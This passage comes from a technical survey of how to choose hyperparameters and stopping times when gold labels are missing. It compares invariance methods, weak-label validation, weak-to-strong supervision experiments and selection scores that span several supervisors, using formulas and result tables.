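The researchers expected this improvement because they had placed the selection environment between the training environments and the target. Still, the experiment suggests that selection data need not match the target exactly. The planted input carried no information in the selection environment, which was enough to reveal models that relied on it. When the planted input was wrong about half the time in training as well, ordinary training scored 0.865 under both rules.

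Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *WOODS*, applied the DomainBed procedure to time series, again with 20 random hyperparameter settings and three repeats. Three of their ten datasets are artificial and modelled on Colored MNIST. In one, the low frequencies of a signal are the shortcut and the high frequencies are the reliable feature, and each agrees with the label at the same rates as in Colored MNIST. The other two use short videos of coloured digits. The task is to predict whether the sum of the current and previous digits is odd or even, and colour is the shortcut.

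With training-environment validation, every method scored about 10% on all three datasets. With target labels, the averages were 54.1% for IRM, 54.7% for V-REx, 26.6% for group DRO and 23.7% for ordinary training. The two invariance penalties, IRM and V-REx, gained the most, but only to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. On the video tasks they scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, so selecting with target labels had mostly picked models that no longer used colour and had learned little else. The frequency task was the only one where either did clearly better than guessing, with 63.7% for V-REx and 58.8% for IRM.

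Choosing when to stop training is a related problem. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues explain that a model learns a simple shortcut early in training, when its accuracy is already very high in the training environments and very low in the target. Any rule that scores models on training-like data is therefore biased towards these early steps. For the artificial datasets, they used target labels to score only the final step of each run. Using the labels to choose the step as well might have favoured stopping even earlier, before the model had learned anything, because an untrained model that guesses would be more accurate in the target than one that had learned the shortcut.

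Evaluating runs only at their final step does not suit real datasets, where a run may have overfitted long before then. For five such datasets, the stopping step was chosen by training-environment validation, and target labels were then used to choose among the 20 runs. The tasks were to recognize sleep stages, imagined movements, signed words and physical activities from recordings of people, across different machines, age groups, laboratories, signers or devices. Target labels raised every method's average accuracy, but by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Both invariance penalties trailed ordinary training with or without target labels. IRM went from 62.6% to 63.2% and V-REx from 59.6% to 60.6%, while ordinary training went from 66.4% to 68.3%.

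### Group labels in the validation set

Methods for reducing uneven performance within one dataset have the same dependence on labels. In the Waterbirds images, most waterbirds appear on water, and the worst group is usually waterbirds on land. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Later methods dropped this requirement but still used group labels to choose hyperparameters.

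*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposed one of the simplest methods. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes over the data, lists the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples counted several times. The method works because the first model learns the shortcut and makes mistakes where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the worst group, which made up 19.1% of the list but 1.2% of the training data.

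Liu and colleagues then chose the number of passes, the extra weight and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Tuned this way, the method reached worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair. Ordinary training reached 72.6% and 47.2%, and group DRO 91.4% and 88.9%. To see how much the group labels contributed, they retuned their method by average validation accuracy, along with Learning from Failure, which also trains a pair of models, and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-fitted fraction of the examples.

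| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average accuracy | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, all three methods fall below the ordinary training results of 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison is unfair, though, because Liu and colleagues tuned ordinary training with group labels. The table shows how much each method depends on the labels, but not whether it would beat ordinary training if both were tuned without them.

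Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing hyperparameters because improving worst-group accuracy usually lowers it. On Waterbirds, the tuned version of Just Train Twice had an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker limits on the network's weights and longer training, and under these conditions a network fits the shortcut and then memorizes the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high with 40 to 60 passes in the first stage and lower with fewer or more.

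*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes several later methods that still need group labels for tuning. One of these, SPARE, separates the groups early in training but uses group-labelled validation data to choose the epoch at which it does so. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Idrissi and colleagues as showing that group information is crucial for choosing between models. Its own method balances the training data across visual concepts that a network finds without labels, while other methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. The paper reports a 3% improvement on Waterbirds over earlier methods that use no group labels.

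Applying these methods to weak supervision raises two difficulties. First, group labels are hard to obtain. The most important group is the items that the supervisors get wrong, and nobody can identify them without knowing the right answers, so a group-labelled validation set would amount to a gold-labelled one. Second, Just Train Twice gives extra weight to training examples on which the first model disagrees with the label. If the labels are weak, the model will be right and the supervisor wrong on some of these examples, so the second model would be trained with extra weight on the supervisor's mistakes. Arefin and colleagues mention that methods of this kind can fail when examples are noisy.

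### Whether the rule or the method is at fault

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that a bad selection rule makes any method look bad, and the Colored MNIST results support them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied training-environment validation and oracle selection to the same 20 training runs per search. On the original target, the IRM models chosen by oracle selection averaged 65.2% accuracy, while those chosen by training-environment validation averaged 10.1%. IRM had produced a model that mostly ignored colour, but training-environment validation did not select it. Avoiding this required little information, since choosing one run out of 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits.

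Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also distinguish building a model that generalizes from recognizing it among the candidates, and they think solving both problems at once may be too hard a research task. They therefore use target labels to study the first problem alone, though they accept that nobody could select models this way in practice.

The reply is much weaker on natural data. On the six other DomainBed datasets, IRM trailed ordinary training by 1.1 points when hyperparameters were selected without target labels and by 1.8 points when they were selected with them. On the five real time-series datasets, its deficit grew from 3.8 points to 5.1. If poor selection were the cause, target labels should have narrowed these gaps. Still, 20 random settings may have been too few to include a good one, since IRM has more hyperparameters to search than ordinary training. The WOODS search, for example,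 drew both IRM's penalty strength, from 0.1 to 100,000, and the step at which the penalty switches on.

Whether the reply applies to weak supervision depends on which datasets weak supervision resembles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in most of their datasets the environment changes how pictures look but probably not which label is right. In Colored MNIST, the environment changes the relation between picture and label. When several supervisors label the same items, the relation between item and label also changes from one supervisor to another, so Colored MNIST is the closer model and its large gap between selection rules is the more relevant result.

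But a wrong choice lowers accuracy more on Colored MNIST than it usually would with a weak supervisor. The shortcut in Colored MNIST is reversed in the target, so a model that relies on it is wrong 90% of the time, while a weak supervisor's habits are usually right more than half the time. In the earlier three-supervisor example, a rule that picked the copy of supervisor A would miss the improvement from a larger λ, but the student would still be as accurate as A.

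## Selecting on held-out weak labels

The obvious way to choose hyperparameters without gold labels is to set aside some weak labels before training and keep the student that agrees with them most often. One can also stop training at the step where this agreement peaks, as Burns and colleagues did on language tasks.

Held-out weak labels catch overfitting to the supervisor's random mistakes. Memorizing those mistakes doesn't help a student predict the held-out labels, so its score suffers. But systematic mistakes also appear in the held-out labels, so a student that has learned the pattern gets credit for repeating them.

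### When weak labels rank students correctly

Take yes-or-no questions, and suppose that each weak label is wrong with probability e, whatever the item. A student with true accuracy a can agree with the label in two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong, which with only two possible answers means that they match. The student's expected score on the weak labels is therefore

$$s=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

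If the weak labels' error rate e is below one half, a student's score s on them rises with its true accuracy a, so the student with the best score is also the most accurate. With e = 0.2, students with true accuracies of 85% and 90% score 71% and 74%.

The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from five points to three, so telling the students apart takes more labels. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². At e = 0.2, it takes about 2.8 times as many weak labels as gold ones, and at e = 0.4, it takes 25 times as many.

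Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related result for any number of classes. They assume that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class, and that the correct label is always more likely than any particular wrong one. A perfect classifier then gets the highest possible score on the noisy labels. They also bound how far a student can be from perfect:

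$$1-a\le\frac{(1-\varepsilon)-s}{\min_{i\neq j}(T_{ii}-T_{ij})}$$

Here ε is the overall share of wrong labels and $T_{ij}$ is the chance that an item of class i receives label j. For yes-or-no labels with a single error rate, the two sides are equal and the formula reduces to the one above.

This guarantee applies only to the best classifier, not to the ranking of the others. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 40% of the items whose true answer is "yes" and 5% of those whose true answer is "no", with equal numbers of each. One student is right on 55% of the "yes" items and 95% of the "no" items, for a true accuracy of 75%. Another is right on 90% of the "yes" items and 80% of the "no" items, for a true accuracy of 85%. On the weak labels, the first scores 70.8% and the second 67.5%. A perfect student would score 77.5%, but a researcher choosing between these two by weak-label accuracy would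 pick the worse one.

Chen and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is at most a 1% chance that a given classifier's measured score exceeds its expected score by more than 0.048. For the best of 20 candidates, the same calculation gives about 0.062. When 30% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, each point of true accuracy moves the score by only 0.4 points, so a score error of 0.048 amounts to 12 points of accuracy. Chen and colleagues call a small noisy validation set reliable, which seems fair for detecting large differences but optimistic for choosing between neighbouring values of λ.

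They tested the idea by picking the network with the best score on noisy validation labels as a teacher and training a second network from it. This improved on many existing methods both on images with artificial label noise and on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photos with real labelling errors.

### When errors depend on the item

The result changes if some items are more likely to be mislabelled than others. Let e(x) be the chance that the label of item x is wrong, with average ē, and let c(x) be 1 if the student is right on x and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score becomes

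$$s=\bar e+(1-2\bar e)\,a-2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(e(x),c(x)\big)$$

The first two terms are the same as before. The covariance is negative when the student tends to be wrong on the items that the supervisor gets wrong, and this raises the score. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a fixed 20% of items. If a student is 90% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's, it scores 74%. An 80% accurate student with independent mistakes scores 68%, but a copy of the supervisor, also 80% accurate, scores 100%.

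Item-dependent errors are therefore harmless as long as every candidate shares them to the same degree. But penalty strength and stopping time are hard to tune on held-out weak labels because they change how much the student shares these errors.

More training data has opposite effects in the two cases. Chen and colleagues show that, under their assumption, a classifier that maximizes its accuracy on enough noisy training labels approaches the perfect one, because no classifier can predict the random part of the labels. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student that fits its weak supervisor's labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. These claims are compatible because a small model's mistakes depend largely on the input, so a larger model can learn them.

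Experiments with artificial noise can miss this distinction even when the noise is described as dependent on the item. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods for training on noisy labels across seven medical datasets. To imitate the mistakes of human experts, they gave each image its own chance of a wrong label, drawn at random around a chosen average, and used a trained network to decide which wrong label was plausible. An image's chance of error therefore doesn't depend on what the image shows. With only two classes, this is uniform noise, and the first formula holds. With more classes, a student can learn which wrong label to expect, but not which images are mislabelled. Ma and colleagues also used datasets with real clinical labelling errors, and found that existing methods did substantially worse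 on these and under heavy noise.

### The three supervisors again

In the earlier example, supervisor A supplies 80% of the labels. If the held-out labels come from the same mixture as the training labels, a student that copies A disagrees with 3.6% of them, and a student that is always right disagrees with 10%. The validation score excludes the penalty, so these figures are the same at every λ.

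Each student's validation score is then its pooled disagreement in the earlier table, which rises with λ as the student improves. Every λ up to 4.4 ties for the lowest disagreement, and at these values the student copies all of A's mistakes. Validation therefore selects a penalty too weak to correct any of them, and a larger validation set makes this wrong choice more likely.

The copy of A disagrees with B and with C on 18% of items each, so it scores better than the truth on held-out labels whenever A supplies more than about 44% of them. If the supervisors are wrong on 20% of items instead of 10%, this threshold falls to 37.5%. One supervisor can therefore distort the choice without supplying a majority of the labels.

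### The early-stopping experiment of Burns and colleagues

Burns and colleagues measured how much this default loses when it is used only to choose when to stop training. They tracked the students' accuracy on gold labels during training and compared the PGR at the end with the PGR at the step where that accuracy was highest. For the language tasks, they also computed the PGR at the step with the highest accuracy on held-out weak labels. They called stopping by gold labels "cheating" because it uses the test labels. Gains below are in percentage points of PGR.

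| Task and model pairs | Gold stopping compared with | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, all pairs | End of training | 15 |
| Language tasks, all pairs | Weak-label stopping | 10 |
| Language tasks, large gaps, plain training | Weak-label stopping | 15 |
| Language tasks, large gaps, confidence loss | Weak-label stopping | 5 |
| Reward modelling | End of training | 5 |

Stopping on weak labels gained about 5 points over training to the end on the language tasks, a third of the gain from stopping on gold labels. These gains are rough because they are differences between medians over many pairs of models. They fit the distinction above, that held-out weak labels expose some overfitting but not the part that consists of learning the supervisor's habits.

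When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on gold labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the decline cannot come from memorizing repeated examples, the usual kind of overfitting. The student had presumably learned the supervisor's systematic errors, which the held-out weak labels also contain.

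The ten points may be a high estimate. Gold stopping picked the best step using the same test labels that then scored it, so it benefited from lucky fluctuations. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly overstated for this reason. Weak-label stopping had no such advantage. The difference in accuracy can also be small. On the task used earlier to illustrate PGR, ten points of PGR correspond to about one point of accuracy.

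The confidence loss cut the advantage of stopping on gold labels from about 15 points to about 5 when the gap between supervisor and student was large. It trains the student on a weighted mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. Over the first fifth of training, the weight on the student's answer rises from zero to 75% for the largest students and 50% for the others. A student trained this way can keep an answer that its supervisor contradicts, so it copies fewer mistakes and the stopping time matters less. But the weight is another hyperparameter to choose.

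They also found that, under plain training, the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. Accuracy on these labels is the rate at which student and supervisor agree. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so the excess must come from items on which both are wrong. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student shares its mistakes on at least 10% of all items.

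Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, larger students were usually more accurate, so choosing the student's size by its score on weak labels would have tended to favor a smaller, less accurate model. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting another's errors, at least with limited data. If so, this would explain why the default helped somewhat in their experiments but loses the whole benefit of the penalty in the three-supervisor example.

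On chess puzzles they trained for five passes over the data without early stopping. Some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model before any training on weak labels. In reward modelling, early stopping with gold labels improved results, as did first training the model on the text of the comparisons without any labels. The two gains added together and brought the results close to those on language tasks and chess, but the gain from early stopping isn't available without gold labels.

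EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the basic experiment on open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It split each dataset into gold labels for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, weak labels for deciding when to stop, and gold labels for the final test. The students outperformed their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. EleutherAI then tried training a second student on the first one's answers, changing the loss in several ways, and filtering or correcting the labels, but none of these helped consistently. The confidence loss came closest, beating ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

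EleutherAI takes these results as a sign that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about the tasks. But the stopping rule throughout was the student's agreement with the supervisor, which may hide the benefit of a method that makes the student disagree. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because EleutherAI did not compare weak-label with gold-label stopping. EleutherAI concludes that the varying results across tasks show the need for a validation set with a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

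### Clean and weak validation sets in weak supervision

In weak supervision, an older line of research, researchers label large amounts of text with hand-written rules and train a model on those labels. One rule for film reviews, for example, marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Researchers have proposed many methods for coping with the rules' errors. *Losses over Labels* (2022) pointed out that WRENCH, the standard benchmark, sets aside 10% of the data with correct labels for validation, which is often enough data to train a model without any weak labels. It also noted that its own method has two extra hyperparameters and so may need more validation data than simpler methods. The same is probably true of invariance methods.

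Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested what happens without the correct labels. They ran five methods on eight English datasets from WRENCH, all using the pretrained language model RoBERTa-base. The simplest just trains the model on the weak labels. Two, BOND and COSINE, have the model learn from its own predictions. The last two, L2R and MLC, use the validation labels to reweight or correct the training labels.

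They chose the hyperparameters and stopping time in three ways: on correctly labelled validation data, on the same data labelled by the rules, or without validation data, by picking five settings at random. They ran each experiment five times. L2R and MLC need validation data, so the comparison without it includes only the other three methods.

They measured each model's relative gain over the weak labels, which is the model's score minus the rules' score, divided by the rules' score. On the film reviews, where a majority vote of the rules is 73.9% accurate, a model with 81.2% accuracy would have a relative gain of about 10%. With correct validation labels, all five methods beat the rules. With weak validation labels, all five "barely outperform the weak labels", and the selected models did no better in this experiment than models with random settings.

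A likely reason, given the covariance formula, is that the rules are fixed functions of the text, so their mistakes on the validation set follow the same patterns as in training. The film reviews have only five rules, and a student that had learned to apply them would match the held-out weak labels almost perfectly but be right about 74% of the time, the same as the rules.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked accuracy during training. Early on, a model pretrained on a large amount of text matched the correct labels more often than the weak ones, but its predictions then moved towards the weak labels. Stopping at the right time gave a model significantly better than the rules, but validating on weak labels did not identify that time. A model pretrained on only a million words fitted the weak labels faster from the start and struggled to beat them at any step.

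Random settings may look better in this comparison than they would for an invariance method. Zhu and colleagues drew them from narrow ranges that made sense for the task, such as three learning rates that differ by at most a factor of 2.5. A penalty strength drawn at random from the far wider range in the WOODS experiments could easily be much too weak or too strong.

They also found that the correct labels are more useful for training than for validation. On most of the classification tasks, training directly on 10 to 20 correct labels per class worked as well as COSINE, one of the best methods, which used the same labels only for validation. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied that this result comes from benchmark tasks that are too easy. They built harder ones with more classes, unequal class sizes or specialist content, and measured how many correct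 labels a model needs before the weak labels stop helping. The number was under 200 on four of six older tasks, but over 1,000 on two of the new ones, which sort bank customers' questions into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31. On a chemistry task, measured by F1 (a score that balances missed cases against false alarms), it rose from 800 to about 1,600 when they improved the rules that produce the weak labels.

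The reply does not contradict the first finding. Zhang and colleagues used correct validation labels to decide when to stop training their weakly supervised models, and used some correctly labelled examples when writing the new rules. Their best results also come from models that trained further on the validation labels. They disagree with Zhu and colleagues about how much weak labels add when correct labels are available, but neither group found a way to choose settings using weak labels alone.

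Both studies concern rules, whose mistakes are easy for a language model to learn. A small language model's errors are probably harder to copy, which may be why weak-label stopping helped a little in Burns and colleagues' experiments but not at all in these two studies. Human supervisors' errors could be easy or hard to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may represent human behaviour well enough to imitate people more easily than current models imitate a small model.

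### Using a known error rate

As a possible way around the problem, Zhu and colleagues mention using the share of wrong labels, if it is known in advance, to set some of the hyperparameters. A student that is always right disagrees with the held-out weak labels exactly as often as the supervisors are wrong, so the researcher could choose the setting whose disagreement is closest to that rate instead of the lowest. In the three-supervisor example the rate is 10%, so among the values of λ in the earlier table, this rule selects 100, with a disagreement of 9.7%, over the copy of A, with 3.6%.

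Matching the error rate can rule out a student that agrees too much with its supervisors, but it cannot show that the student's disagreements fall on the items the supervisors mislabeled. A copy of A that reverses about 7% of its answers at random also disagrees with 10% of the held-out labels, yet it is wrong on about 15% of items. The error rate must also be estimated, most directly by checking a sample of the supervisors' labels against gold ones.

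## Scores computed across supervisors

Supervisors B and C do not make supervisor A's mistakes, so their labels could reveal that a student is copying A, but pooling the held-out weak labels discards this information. If the labels are kept separate by supervisor, a selection criterion can use how each student's disagreement rate varies across supervisors. Researchers have proposed several such criteria for models trained on several environments.

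None of the studies below used weak supervisors as environments. They used photographs, digits and online text, with labels that were either gold or wrong at random. The closest thing to a test is the work of Makantasis and colleagues on 50 human raters, which had no gold labels to check the result against. We therefore have to work out from examples how these scores would behave with weak supervisors. Most of the examples here reuse the three supervisors A, B and C, each wrong on an independent 10% of items.

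### Leaving one supervisor out

DomainBed's leave-one-environment-out selection applies directly, with supervisors as the environments. For each hyperparameter setting, a separate student is trained without each supervisor in turn. The setting's score is the average disagreement between these students and their left-out supervisors on held-out items. With three supervisors and 20 settings, this takes 60 training runs, plus one for the final student.

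This could work because, in the covariance formula for weak-label scores, the covariance is zero if the missing supervisor's mistakes are independent of those of the supervisors who trained the student. The missing supervisor's labels then rank students in the same order as gold labels would.

Suppose again that A supplies 80% of the labels, that B and C supply 10% each, and that the student can learn only the truth and A's mistakes. Without A, the student learns the truth at any penalty strength and disagrees with A on 10% of items. Without B, A supplies eight ninths of the labels, so a student trained with no penalty copies A and disagrees with B on 18% of items. The same happens without C. The average is 15.3%, and it falls as λ rises:

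| λ | Student's true error | Pooled disagreement | Average with the missing supervisor | Disagreement with the worst supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.4 | 10% | 3.6% | 15.3% | 18% |
| 8.9 | 5% | 6.8% | 13.0% | 14% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 8.6% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 10.4% |

The true error, the pooled disagreement and the last column are for the student trained on all three supervisors. Pooled validation would give a λ of 4.4 or less, whereas leaving supervisors out would give 100.

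Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assume that the target comes from the same population as the training environments. This does not quite fit weak supervisors, because the target is the truth, not another fallible supervisor. The rule estimates how well the student would agree with a new weak supervisor of the same general kind, which is a guide to accuracy only if that supervisor would make different mistakes from the training supervisors.

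The rule also scores students that differ from the one it delivers. If a student can learn every supervisor's mistakes, then with three supervisors it can answer as the majority does and be wrong on 2.8% of items. With two supervisors, there is no majority on the 18% of items where they disagree. A student that follows them where they agree and picks a side at random where they don't is wrong on 10% of items and disagrees with the third supervisor on 18%. The score then makes the setting look much worse than it is. A similar effect may have contributed to the rule's poor results in DomainBed.

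### The worst supervisor

Toyota and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy*, argue that the usual selection rules fail because they don't match the goal of invariance methods. These methods are meant to keep the error low in the worst environment, including unseen ones, but pooled validation adds up the errors and leave-one-out validation averages them, so neither estimates the maximum. The natural alternative is to train one student per hyperparameter setting on all the supervisors, measure how often it disagrees with each supervisor on held-out items, and keep the student whose highest disagreement rate is lowest.

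In the three-supervisor example, the truth scores 10% and the copy of A scores 18%, so this rule picks the truth. The last column of the table shows the same ordering across the whole range of λ. The rule needs only one training run per setting.

A plain average with equal weight for each supervisor would also have worked there, since the copy averages 12%. It fails when most of the supervisors share a mistake. Suppose A and B make exactly the same mistakes, C's are independent, and all three supply equal shares. A student that copies A and B disagrees with the three supervisors on 0%, 0% and 18% of items, an average of 6%, which beats the truth's 10%. Leaving one supervisor out also fails, because without A the student still learns the mistakes from B and agrees with A perfectly. The leave-one-out average is 6% at λ = 0 and close to 12.7% at a large λ, so the rule would switch the penalty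 off. The worst-supervisor score is still 18% for the copy and 10% for the truth, because it only takes one supervisor without the shared mistakes to expose the copy.

That sensitivity to a single supervisor is a weakness when the supervisor is inaccurate. Suppose C is wrong on 30% of items, in a way the student can learn, and A and B are each wrong on an independent 10%. The true labels then have a worst score of 30%. The student described earlier, which adopts 37% of C's mistakes, disagrees with each supervisor on about 19% of items, so its worst score is better even though it is wrong on 11% of items. Subtracting each supervisor's error rate before taking the maximum would fix this. The true labels would then score zero, and the student would score about nine points because of its disagreement with A and B. But estimating the error rates takes gold labels.

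### Groups found without group labels

When there is only one supervisor, or nobody knows which supervisor gave which label, the environments have to be inferred from the data. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) does this for datasets such as Waterbirds. Its method, EVaLS, starts from an ordinarily trained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and splits a held-out labelled set in two. It retrains the last layer on the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss items in each class from one half. High-loss items should come mostly from minority groups and low-loss items from majority groups, so the mixture should be roughly balanced. EVaLS uses the other half to choose k and the strength of a penalty on the weights, which meant comparing 135 combinations for Waterbirds.

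Scoring a combination requires environments, which come from an earlier method called EIIL. Given the original network, EIIL searches for the two-way split of the items that makes the IRMv1 gradient as large as possible, meaning the split across which the network looks least invariant. Splitting each part again by class label gives four environments for a two-class task, and the score is the lowest accuracy among the four.

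They also ran the method with the true group labels for selection and changed nothing else, so the comparison shows the effect of the selection score alone. They then tried two cruder divisions. One separates the items the original network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and the other does the same after replacing the network's trained last layer with a randomly initialized one. The figures are accuracies on the true worst group.

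| How the settings were chosen | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Environments from EIIL | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |
| Correct against incorrect, random last layer | 88.7% | 78.1% | 82.4% |
| Correct against incorrect, trained network | 82.1% | 48.4% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 66.4% | 47.4% | 18.7% |

UrbanCars contains pictures of cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Using inferred environments lowered the score by at most 1.4 points here, which is within the variation between runs. Inferred environments were less reliable with AFR, which reweights held-out items instead of selecting them. When Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced the true groups with inferred ones, AFR's score fell from 90.4% to 82.6% on Waterbirds and from 82.0% to 72.5% on CelebA.

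Inferred environments may have an advantage when the researcher knows about one shortcut but not another. This was tested on a constructed dataset with two shortcuts, only one of them labelled. At the strongest setting of the unlabelled shortcut, selecting hyperparameters on the known groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 48.5%, and selecting them on inferred environments gave 51.2%. The gap was also about three points at the two weaker settings, though results varied by up to five points between runs. Similarly, a researcher who has noticed one of a supervisor's habits may not know about others.

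But the division has to separate the groups. They measured this by the difference in the minority group's share between the two inferred parts of a class. In Waterbirds, the difference was 16.6 points for one class and 50.5 for the other. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, it was 0.8 points for the minority class, and they treated that dataset as outside the method's scope.

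All of this relied on correct or nearly correct class labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues attribute the cruder division's 48.4% on CelebA to noisy labels and corrupted images, since an item the network appears to get wrong may just have the wrong label. Weak labels make this problem much worse. Suppose that one supervisor is wrong on 20% of items and that the original network is right on all of them. The environment of "incorrect" items then consists entirely of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that is always right has 0% accuracy there and a copy of the supervisor has 100%, so the worst-environment score selects the copy. EIIL is not obviously safer. With binary labels, separating the items where the network matches the label from those where it does not exactly maximizes EIIL's objective. EIIL did much better than the cruder division on CelebA, which suggests that its search stopped short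 of this maximum.

### The difference between classes

Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, proposed a simpler score that does not infer any groups. They compute the accuracy on each class separately and average the differences over all pairs of the C classes:

$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\text{Acc}_i-\text{Acc}_j\big|$$

Training stops where this number is lowest. The accuracy on a class is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups, so if no two groups differ by more than ε, no two classes can either. A small class difference is therefore necessary for equal accuracy across groups, but not sufficient. Suppose that in each of two classes, the majority group makes up 95% of the examples, and a model is right on 94% of the majority and 14% of the minority. Its accuracy is 90% on both classes, so the class difference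 is zero. A model that guesses uniformly at random also has a class difference of zero.

Their own training method, BAM, resembles Just Train Twice. It gives every training item an extra learned term that can absorb the item's label, which keeps the network from learning the hard items, and it then continues to train the same network with extra weight on the items it still gets wrong. They tuned both methods with true group labels and with the class difference:

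| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, group labels | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM, class difference | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |
| Just Train Twice, group labels | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| Just Train Twice, class difference | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Tuning on the class difference lost at most 3.4 points, far less than Just Train Twice lost when Liu and colleagues tuned it on average accuracy. Li and colleagues report that a low class difference coincided with a high worst-group accuracy in every dataset they tried, including artificial ones in which they varied the sizes of the classes and groups, though all the datasets had two or three classes. They had no theory to explain why the link was so reliable.

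With weak labels, the score can rank a copy of the supervisor above a student that is always right, even when the supervisor's mistakes are random within each class. The earlier supervisor mislabels 40% of the true "yes" items and 5% of the true "no" items, so its "yes" labels are right 92% of the time and its "no" labels 70% of the time. A student that is always right therefore has a class difference of 22 points, while a copy of the supervisor has a class difference of zero.

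The same formula might work better if it compared supervisors instead of classes. The true labels differ from A, B and C equally often, so the average difference between supervisors is zero. For the copy of A, the differences are 18, 18 and 0 points, which average 12. This score is another form of V-REx's variance penalty, and it also fails to detect a student that guesses.

### Adding a measure of variation to accuracy

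Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, built a score for how invariant a model's internal representation is, scaled so that ordinary training gets 1 and perfect invariance gets 0. They note that a representation that is the same for every input also gets 0, which makes the point about guessing more general. So any usable score has to combine invariance with accuracy. Three groups have tried this or something close to it.

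*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021), by Wald and colleagues, proposes that a model should be calibrated in every training environment at once. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the items to which it gives a 90% chance of "yes" are labeled "yes". The paper proves that, in a linear setting with unlimited data, a model calibrated in enough different environments does not use the misleading patterns. Wald and colleagues call the resulting training penalty CLOvE. They also found that calibration on validation data from the training environments was a useful criterion for choosing between models. They regard the theory as motivating the practice rather than justifying it.

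The example with three supervisors shows why this might help. A student that is always right matches each supervisor's labels on 90% of items, so with a stated confidence of 90% it is calibrated for all three. The copy of A matches A on 100% of items and B and C on 82%, so no single confidence is calibrated for all three. Ordinary training on the pooled labels would give it a confidence of 96.4%, which is off by 3.6 points for A and 14.4 points for B and C. As before, the result fails when the supervisors have unequal error rates. If C is wrong on 30% of items, a student that is always right is no longer calibrated for all three, but a student that adopts 37% of C's mistakes can be, because it matches each supervisor on about 81% of items.

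*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), by Ye and colleagues, analyzes single features, such as the output of one unit in a network. A feature's informativeness is how much its distribution differs between labels, and its variation is how much its distribution for a given label changes between environments. The theory assumes that informative features that vary little between the training environments will not vary much more in new ones. The paper therefore selects the model with the highest validation accuracy minus a multiple of the variation. On all the datasets tested, this criterion chose models with higher average accuracy in unseen environments than validation accuracy alone did.

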